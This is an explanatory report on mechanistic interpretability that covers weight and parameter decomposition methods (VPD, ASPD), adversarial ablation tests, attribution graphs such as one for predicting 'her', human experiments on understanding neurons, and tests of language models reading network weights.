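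In their largest test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They then trained the non-zero weights further and reached a loss of 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45. Their method used about 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch.

On two of four tasks, the two approaches gave circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuit did almost no harm or even helped, while removing the decomposed GPT-2's circuit clearly did harm. The comparison did not test Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, in which about one in 1,000 weights is non-zero. The sparse model had about a third as many non-zero weights as the dense original, and Yan and colleagues had left out the limit on active neurons.

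To check that sparsity was responsible for the small circuits, Yan and colleagues also split one matrix exactly into two dense ones, in two different ways. Both dense versions needed more edges for the same performance. The method also gave small circuits for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether it would work for the whole model.

There is much less evidence that people can understand the new units. The researchers looked at six units from a circuit that compares numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. A different sample of text, starting point or level of sparsity can also produce different units, so two researchers could end up with different graphs of the same model, each with a similar loss. Given Drori's results, the circuits also need stricter checks, because Yan and colleagues tested them with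 mean ablation.

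## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition also starts from a trained network. It divides the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and looks for a division in which the network needs only a few pieces to process each input. A piece can involve many neurons or several attention heads, so researchers don't have to assume in advance that neurons or heads are the right parts.

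### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, made from two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. A weight matrix *W* is then a sum of such pieces:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Given an input *x*, each piece multiplies its *u* by the dot product of *x* and its *v*, then adds the result to the output. So *v* determines which inputs the piece responds to, and *u* determines the direction of what it adds.

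Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). It is the sum of these two pieces:

| Piece | *u* | *v* | Rows of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) and (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

For the input (1, 1), the dot product with *v*₁ is 2 and the dot product with *v*₂ is 0. Piece 1 alone gives 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2), the same as the whole matrix, so we can remove piece 2 without changing the output. For the input (1, −1), we can remove piece 1 instead.

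The same matrix is also the sum of its two columns, one piece with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). If the data consists of multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first division is better because each input needs only one piece, while the column division needs both. If the data consists of multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column division is better. The components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

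The method can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate features in superposition. But then the *v* lists can't all be at right angles to each other, so the unneeded pieces still have small effects, much like interference weights.

### Four aims

Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to meet four conditions:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
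2. As few as possible are needed on any one input.
3. Any set that includes the needed components gives the same output as the full network.
4. Each component is as simple as possible. (Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.)

The third condition excludes divisions that only look right. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, and somebody divides it into three pieces: 1 for texts about dogs, 1 for texts about cats, and −1 that supposedly no text needs. The pieces add up to 1, and the dog piece alone gives the right answer on every dog text. But keeping the cat piece as well makes the weight 2, and keeping the third piece instead makes it 0. With enough pieces like these, a decomposition could store the right answer to every training example without revealing anything about how the network works.

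Goodfire's current method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced the basic idea, which Lee Sharkey of Goodfire describes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* as a sort of "model unmerging". Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) needed less computation because it used rank-one pieces. It tested these pieces by removing random combinations of them, which Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares to taking blocks out of a Jenga tower without making it fall. Both methods were mainly for toy models.

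### Training against the worst case

To find out which components an input needs, VPD trains a second neural network alongside them. For every component and every token, this network estimates an importance between 0 (safe to remove) and 1 (must stay). Training then runs the original model with each component scaled to a strength of

strength = importance + (1 − importance) × *r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and the model's predictions should stay the same whichever it has.

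Nobody can test every combination of strengths, so VPD samples them in two ways. The first picks each *r* at random. The second, called adversarial ablation, searches for the values of *r* that change the model's predictions most, adjusting them step by step in the direction that increases the change.

Random samples can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded components each shift an output by 0.01 at full strength, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random strengths, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.03. A search can find the combination that keeps the 50 upward shifts at full strength and removes the rest, which gives an error of 0.5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial samples, they found combinations that did much more damage than the random ones.

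The final tests use the same strengths for every text in a batch to keep the search from exploiting random noise. During training, the search carries its strengths over from one batch to the next and improves them three times per training step, which takes less compute than starting again with each batch.

Training also penalises the total importance of the components, so that few are needed. A second penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a component is needed. Without this second penalty, nothing would discourage one component from doing two unrelated jobs. A component fully needed on four tokens adds a penalty of 4 × log₂(1 + 4) ≈ 9.3, while two components fully needed on two tokens each add 2 × 2 × log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 6.3 in total, so training favours separating the jobs.

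The components never add up exactly to the original weights, so the method keeps the difference for each matrix. It treats this difference as always unneeded and penalises its size.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The method could use up to 38,912 components but used only 9,972. On average, each token needed 205 of these, about 2%.

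The importance network is much larger than the model it describes. Its stated dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters. When it estimates whether a component is needed at a given token, it can use the model's activations throughout the text, including at later tokens. A reader can inspect the components, but nobody has interpreted the network that makes these estimates.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different components in place. The last column gives the point in the model's original training at which it had the same loss.

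| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the components judged unneeded does more harm than leaving them at random strengths, so some of them evidently still contribute. The last column looks alarming partly because language models improve quickly early in training and slowly afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when an earlier study replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, the resulting model performed only as well as one given 10% of GPT-4's training.

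Adversarial ablation is a much harder test. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no difference. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the altered model gave almost no probability to tokens the original expected. The model therefore depends on some combinations of supposedly unneeded components. The researchers don't think a decomposition has to survive an unlimited search, but they expect a better one could survive a much longer search than this.

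### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did under all three ways of counting parts. But this comparison favours VPD because it is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained to imitate each layer separately.

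VPD no longer did better than the transcoders once they were also trained to preserve the final predictions. The best of them increased the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. However, some of these transcoders had been trained on the original model's activations at each layer, and when they instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss increased by about 2.9 to 3.5. They seem to have learned something that works only under their training conditions. VPD's results were almost the same with either kind of activations.

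To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's components did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They did better than the features of transcoders trained on the final predictions. The test shows that the passages have something in common, but not what the component does. Another language model wrote labels for the components from 30 examples each, and some labels were wrong. For instance, they left out that two components respond mainly to a token's position near the start of the text.

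VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. When a transcoder has more features available, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number of nodes depends on the transcoder size the researcher chose. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components in each of four runs, which had half, one, two and four times the usual number available. (This count uses a stricter definition of "in use" than the 9,972 above.) The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

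They also counted the small-dictionary features that had more than one close match in a larger dictionary. These made up 57% of the features in a transcoder with 4,000 features per layer, but only 2.7% of VPD's components. This second result is weaker evidence, because VPD's components seldom match closely between runs. Across runs with different random starting points, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for *u* and 0.52 for *v*. For whole components, which match only if both lists do, the average was 0.28. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on their output directions. Two researchers could therefore agree on how many parts the model has and still get noticeably different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

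### Connections between components

Attention layers show best how components can form a graph, because transcoders do not apply to them. VPD divides the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so each pair of a query component and a key component has a strength computed from the weights:

static strength = *u* of the query component · *u* of the key component

The full formula also adjusts for the scale of the components and the distance between the two tokens. The only fact it uses from the data is the usual sign of each component's activation, and it is otherwise the same for every text. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query components and 48 key components were in use, which makes only 720 pairs, although each pair has a separate strength for every head and distance.

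The strength on a particular text also depends on how active the two components are:

strength on this text = activation of query component × static strength × activation of key component

If the static strength is 0.5 and the activations are 4 and 3, the pair adds 6 to the attention score. If the key component is inactive, the pair adds nothing. The attention score is the sum over all pairs, so a reader can remove one pair and see how the head's attention changes.

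One query component, for example, responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its static strengths link it to two key components, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The data show that the query component is strongly active on most linking verbs but usually matters only after words like "it" and "there". In "she is", neither key component provides a match. A reader who saw only the weights might guess that the query component matters whenever a linking verb appears. The data also show that the mechanism sometimes wrongly connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

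Another pair of components makes the layer attend to recent tokens. Both are needed on nearly every token, and their static strength is high at short distances and low or negative at longer ones. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Someone who studied each head separately would have seen several "previous token" heads instead of one mechanism that spans them.

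### How the model chooses "her"

To trace a computation through all the layers, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs with components as nodes. An edge from one component to another is

sensitivity of the later component to the earlier one × activation of the earlier one × importance of the earlier one

The sensitivity counts only direct effects, without those that pass through other components.

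After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction even under adversarial ablation, and found 150. The two strongest pathways to "her" are fairly easy to follow:

- At "princess", components in the first MLP layer detect a female word. The last attention layer copies this information to "lost", where an output component raises the probability of "her". If the researchers remove this output component from the full model, the top prediction becomes "his".
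- At "lost", components in the first MLP layer respond to the verb. They feed into components in the third MLP layer that make pronouns like "her" more likely.

Searching without adversarial ablation produced a much simpler graph, with just six components, nearly all from these two pathways. It gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than the full model's, and also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But under adversarial ablation the probability fell below 0.05%, so the graph must be missing components that matter, including whatever suppresses other continuations.

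Drori found the same problem in circuits pruned from sparse models, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it casts doubt on most of the small circuits other methods have found. Their larger graph is also incomplete, since adversarial ablation lowers its probability for "her" to 44.3%. They explain its two main pathways but do not try to explain all 150 components.

Part of the explanation carries over to a similar prompt, "The prince lost". Its graph has 160 components, and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the "princess" graph. The 95 include the verb pathway but not the female pathway. The small graph for "prince" also has six components, and when the researchers ran the "princess" prompt through these alone, the model predicted "his". They infer that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

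### Editing the model by hand

If a component does a particular job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a component in the third MLP layer that responds to the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to a colon elsewhere. They replaced its *u* with a direction that favours the token "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

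The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the hand edit precise and predictable but acknowledges the gap in performance. The researchers chose this task because the model had several components that dealt only with emoticons, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

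*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the components of the same model to guide further training. Results improved when the project trained only the one component whose description mentioned nothing but German. Both examples suggest that labels can help people find a useful place to intervene, at least for narrow behaviours.

### What the method leaves unexplained

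An attribution graph shows how strongly one component influenced another but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The main difficulty is in the MLP layers, where several components can feed the same neuron and the neuron's response depends on their sum. Bushnaq and colleagues measured roughly how often components interact in this way. In the first MLP layer, many of the strong interactions were within groups of related components or involved a few components that interact with almost everything. That would make the layer easier to describe than if every component interacted with every other, but they call the evidence very preliminary.

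They also lack a general measure of how simple a component is. Even a rank-one component can have two functions, one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and some of VPD's components seemed to work this way.

A different objection, from a reader of the researchers' announcement, was that the method looks for components needed on few tokens, but the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind a model's attempts to hide its deception, might be active much of the time. The researchers replied that VPD had found the components for attending to recent tokens, even though these are needed on nearly every token. They conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token.

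The compute needed to split the weights is another limit. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces it by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of texts. This suits a reader interested in a particular behaviour, but it doesn't produce a graph of the whole network.

### Tying components to features

Bushnaq and colleagues consider parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao and colleagues tested VPD on larger models in September 2026 and got poor results. They propose an alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns features and weight components together. Each feature has one component as its partner, and the component is switched on only when the feature is active:

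output = sum of (*v* · *x*) × *u* over the components that are switched on

The method trains the features to reconstruct the model's activations, as in a sparse autoencoder, and the components to reconstruct the weight matrix's output. People can therefore interpret a component through the feature it reads from the activations or writes to them. Training is also easier in a deep model because the method checks each matrix's output instead of the final predictions many layers later.

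The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with about 32 active components per token. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder adapted to a single matrix. Guessing would score 0.20 on the odd-one-out test. In the editing test, they chose a feature, deleted the components that affected it most, and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the change was no better confined than if they had deleted random components.

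| Test | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Odd one out | Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Odd one out | Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Editing | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Editing | Gemma 2 2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Editing | Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's components were no easier to recognise than expected by chance in the two larger models. VPD might do better with different penalty settings, because Cao and colleagues used the same ones in all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty on importance usually needs adjusting for each new model. However, Cao and colleagues report that a version of VPD that adjusted this penalty automatically did not change their conclusions.

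The case for ASPD over the transcoder is less clear. ASPD's large lead in editing Qwen3-8B comes mostly from adjusting the scores by comparison with random deletions. Before that adjustment, the two methods scored almost the same (0.053 and 0.050).

ASPD also drops two of VPD's four aims. Its components need not add up to the original weights, and the model need not keep working when any combination of unneeded components is put back. Cao and colleagues left out these requirements because adding them to the transcoder mostly made its results worse, and their effects on VPD were mixed. As a result, ASPD's components are easier to interpret in large models, but it is less certain that they are parts of the original network rather than a good imitation of it.

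To build a graph, the researchers split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. The strength of most connections is the dot product of the earlier component's *u* and the later one's *v*, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the earlier component contributes when the later one is active. The strength therefore combines weights with data, as in the weighted graphs of learned features.

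The researchers used this score to study the circuit that supplies the missing name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. One component in an early head responds to repeated names and feeds into components of a later head that helps the model avoid predicting the repeated name. When the researchers deleted one query component and one key component from that later head, the attention pattern behind this effect largely disappeared. The weight components thus fit the known circuit, but some are less specific than the researchers expected. For example, they looked for a component that responds to a token following "John" and found one that responds to a token following any name.

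## Testing whether people understand the result

In most of the work described so far, the researchers who made a summary also judged whether it was understandable, or had a language model judge it. Some researchers have run controlled experiments with other people, but nearly all of these test one node at a time.

### Guessing which image activates a neuron

A simple way to test whether someone understands a neuron is to show them pictures of what activates it, then ask which of two new images will activate it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did this with neurons from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the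 neuron more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations. With real photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly 72% of the time with feature visualisations and 91% with photographs. Participants who knew this kind of network did no better than those who didn't.

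The researchers deliberately made the task easy, so these scores are close to the best anyone could expect. They also admit that they were often surprised by correct choices and could not tell how the participants had made them.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People may need only a vague idea of what a neuron does to tell two extreme images apart. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. One square lowers the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the neuron more. If the neuron responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should lower the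 activation more than covering a paw.

The 323 participants, recruited online, scored 60% with no reference images, 67% with feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of picture. Two simple rules that use no information about the neuron scored 63%. One is to choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object, and the other is to choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area. The pictures improved on these rules by only about four percentage points.

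Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. One limit of the task is that a fixed-size square may not neatly cover the part of the image that matters.

### Whether larger models are easier to understand

A larger network might give each feature its own neuron and so be easier to read. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by comparing nine image classifiers on the two-photograph task. The classifiers had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

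Participants scored about 80% on every model when they had photographs as references, so scale made no practical difference. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, the smallest and oldest of the nine models. Researchers who repeat the Circuits project on a modern classifier therefore can't expect its neurons to be easier to name.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understand the neurons. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with photographs slightly less extreme than the very top and bottom of each neuron's range. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were feature visualisations. Many neurons that had been easy to predict became hard. Participants had apparently learned what excites a neuron most, but not how it behaves in general.

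### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Scores should have dropped to the 50% expected from guessing, but participants still got 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. If those all show sky and one of the two new photographs shows sky, the other is probably right, whatever the neuron detects.

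In the 2023 experiment, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. The order reverses when these scores are compared with the new baselines from elimination. Participants scored 23 points above the baseline on ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it on ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 participants passed the quality checks.

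On the pointing task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, an ordinary classifier called ViT-B scored 86, and four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Participants felt most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, but DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. A reader's confidence that they understand a node is therefore poor evidence that they do.

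The researchers found no significant link between how well a model performs and how well people understand its features, but with only six models they could easily have missed one. Features that are active in a small, well-defined area seemed easier to understand. The 2023 experiment found no reliable relationship of this kind among single neurons, so the pattern may hold between models but not within them.

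### Tools that display whole graphs

People can pass all these tests without knowing anything about the connections between nodes. Several tools display the connections too, but their developers have mostly evaluated the tools in other ways.

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, built an interactive display of InceptionV1 with a graph for each class. They find the neurons that are most active across a class's images and the earlier neurons that influence those most, then draw these neurons with pictures. The graph for tench, a fish, includes a neuron for hands holding a fish, presumably because anglers pose with their catch. The researchers support the tool with examples of discoveries they made while using it themselves. A test could measure whether people who have seen the tench graph predict more accurately how the network responds to a picture that shows a tench but no hands.

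*ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes NeuroCartography, a 2021 tool that groups neurons in the same layer when similar images activate them and treats each group as a concept. Asking people whether the neurons in a group belong together would test whether the groups make sense to them, but not whether they can follow the network's computation through a graph with those groups as nodes.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software that builds attribution graphs for language models from learned features. The user reads examples for each feature, labels it, and groups features that seem to do the same job. The researchers checked two graphs by changing the model's activations. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they reversed and amplified the "Texas" features and strengthened the "California" ones, the top answer changed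 from Austin to Sacramento. This supports their labels, but earlier work had reported the same mechanism in other models, so they knew what to look for.

Hanna and colleagues call the labelling and grouping "highly manual", and later tools use language models for this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping. It found a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. They report that its groups were as interpretable as those made by people, but they measured interpretability with automated scores. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the descriptions. For the figures in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Claude helped reduce each graph to its most important paths, so someone may understand a figure without understanding the full graph.

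The same gap appears in work on image models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people from outside the field rated individual learned features as more interpretable than neurons, but the researchers tested the circuits built from those features by ablation and similar measurements on the model.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can use a whole graph of any of the five kinds in this report to predict what a network will do. There seem to be no controlled human studies of even single parts for clusters found from weights, parameter components, or networks trained with few connections. The best evidence for a whole circuit is still the correct prediction that Gao and colleagues made from their bracket circuit, but they had found that circuit themselves.

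One reason is the time these tests take. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to name two learned features from images and then predict how active each would be in different parts of ten more images. At that rate, one person would need about 31 hours for the 150 components that Bushnaq and colleagues found behind the word "her", before looking at any connections.

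### Why small graphs can be hard to understand

Instead of testing human readers, researchers often use measures that are easier to compute, most commonly the number of edges. Suppose a graph has one edge from "cat" to "say purr" and another from "car" to "say garage". Merging the nodes halves the count, leaving a single edge from "cat or car" to "say purr or garage", but a reader can no longer tell whether cats make the model say "garage". Fewer edges help only if the nodes stay at least as clear as before and the graph still matches the network. The small circuits in Drori's experiments often did not match the network.

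There is little evidence from studies with people on whether sparser summaries are easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether neurons that are seldom active were easier for participants to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. However, they looked at how often a neuron is active rather than how many connections it has.

Another measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a summary down, but length alone doesn't tell us whether people will find a summary easier to understand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If any node could connect to any other, there would be 132 possible edges, so it would take about 7 bits to specify one edge and about 63 to specify all nine. The label "detects an opening quote" has 24 characters, which take 192 bits in ordinary text. Deleting the labels would therefore make the description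 much shorter, but it would also make the circuit unreadable. In other cases a shorter description can help, as when one pattern, rotated, describes a whole family of curve detectors.

### Scoring labels with a language model

Researchers usually score labels by how well a language model can predict activations from them, the same kind of score used to select the labels for Llama's neurons. They then combine the scores for single features into an overall score, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes. This is similar to the tests with people, but the score can be high for the wrong reasons.

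Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring learned features. The scores come from a test in which a model is given a short text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the feature's description. The website had usually cut the text so that the token with the highest activation was in the middle. Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 97.9%. The language models that read the description scored 83.8%, and guessing would score 50%.

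The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on inactive examples were placed at random, the rule would score 88.0% and no longer be clearly better than the language models. The language models also showed little sign of having used this shortcut. The scores may therefore be sound, but on their own they can't show that a description is good.

A better test compares each description with one from a different feature. Chen did this on ordinary text cut at random places. One scoring model's predictions correlated with the features' real activations at 0.33 when it was given the right descriptions and at 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled, so those descriptions contained information about the features.

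Even a sound score only measures how well a language model can use a label. A list of 40 word fragments in six languages might help a model predict a feature very well but mean nothing to most people. The score also doesn't measure connections, so every label in a graph could score well while its edges remained impossible to follow.

### Language models that read the weights

A language model might also read the weights directly, without a summary. Takehi and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this. Given a small network's weights, it named the game the network had learned to play. It also raised another model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights.

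Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the part of this claim about reading on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained small convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters each on five collections of images. Claude received all of a network's weights as text and had to work out what the network had learned. It had no calculator, could not run the network, and did not know the names of the collections or their classes.

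Claude was good at noticing patterns in the numbers. It worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it saw that the weights into the ten outputs form two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. It also recognised the dataset, and in a later test named all ten classes in the right order.

To find out where the names came from, Ahmed reordered the network's outputs, which doesn't change its computation. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes as if they were in CIFAR-10's usual order. It was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For instance, it labeled the car and truck outputs as deer and horses. Claude had read the grouping from the weights and apparently supplied the names from memory.

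Other tests also suggest that Claude relied on familiar datasets:

| What Claude received | What it concluded |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network with its weights scrambled | CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence instead of 90% |
| Network for photographs of fast food | CIFAR-10 |
| Network for Japanese characters | handwritten digits |
| Network for satellite images, 99.57% accurate | photographs of animals, with trees as "frog" |

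The third case shows that the weights did matter, because Claude correctly described simple strokes in shades of grey even though the prompt mentioned colour images. But Claude reported looking closely at only the first and last layers and sampling the ones between. Some conclusions it drew from such samples were wrong. For a network that tells cats from dogs, Claude looked at 10 of 78 hidden neurons and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image, where it expected ears. Across all 78, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

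Most of these results come from a single run, and Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input, so the results do not show that language models in general cannot trace weights. Ahmed notes that other researchers have trained models specifically to read weights, with a separate program for some of the arithmetic, and report up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers.

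### What a machine reader can tell us about people

If a language model named every class correctly even after Ahmed had changed their order, this would show that the weights contain enough information to identify the classes, and that a reader can extract it without running the network. It would not show that a person could do the same. At one weight per second, reading alone would take a person about 35 hours for 125,000 weights.

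Perfect predictions would show even less about human understanding if the machine reader made them by multiplying all the weights, which is just running the network. People need a shorter way to work out the answer. A machine reader could help by finding one and explaining it, but the explanation would be a new summary that researchers would still have to test on people.

A machine's failure to understand a summary is weak evidence that people would fail too. Most people can see at a glance that the strong weights in a grid lie along a curve, which is much harder to notice in a list of numbers.

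But people can make the same mistake as Claude. Someone who sees a graph with nodes labelled "whiskers", "fur" and "cat" can guess how the nodes connect from what they already know about cats. A fair test has to separate such guesses from what the reader learned from the graph.

### How to test a summary

The following procedure works for any of the five kinds of summary:

1. Find readers who did not help make the summary, and divide them into three groups at random. Give one group the real graph, one a graph with its labels on the wrong nodes or its edges rearranged, and one only a description of the network's task. Don't tell the first two groups which graph they have.
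2. Ask everyone to predict the network's output on new inputs. Include ordinary inputs as well as extreme ones, and some where the obvious guess is wrong.
3. Ask everyone to predict the effect of an edit, such as removing a node, including which outputs will stay the same. The hand edit that changed how a model completes emoticons would make a good question.
4. Record all the predictions, then run the network and compare how often each group was right.

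The three-pixel network from the start of this report shows why the choice of questions matters. Suppose the false graph swaps the labels "left" and "middle". Someone who reads it correctly will make these predictions:

| Left, middle, right | Real output | Prediction from the false graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last input is useless for the test because both graphs lead to the same answer. Swapping "left" and "right" instead would not change any prediction in the table, since the network treats the two outer pixels alike. But it would change the predicted effect of removing neuron A, which is a reason to ask people about edits as well as outputs.

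*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's usefulness as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. Suppose readers predict correctly 75% of the time with the real graph, 65% with the false one and 60% with neither. The real graph's usefulness is then 15 percentage points, but only 10 of those depend on the graph being correct. The other five might come from the labels, which give readers a list of relevant concepts even when the labels are in the wrong places. With 50 answers per group, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, but that would be unlikely with 400 independent answers per group.

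When a reader of the real graph makes a wrong prediction, it's worth working out what a correct reading of the graph would predict. If that prediction is right, the reader has misunderstood the graph, but if it's the same wrong prediction, the reader has understood a graph that misdescribes the network.
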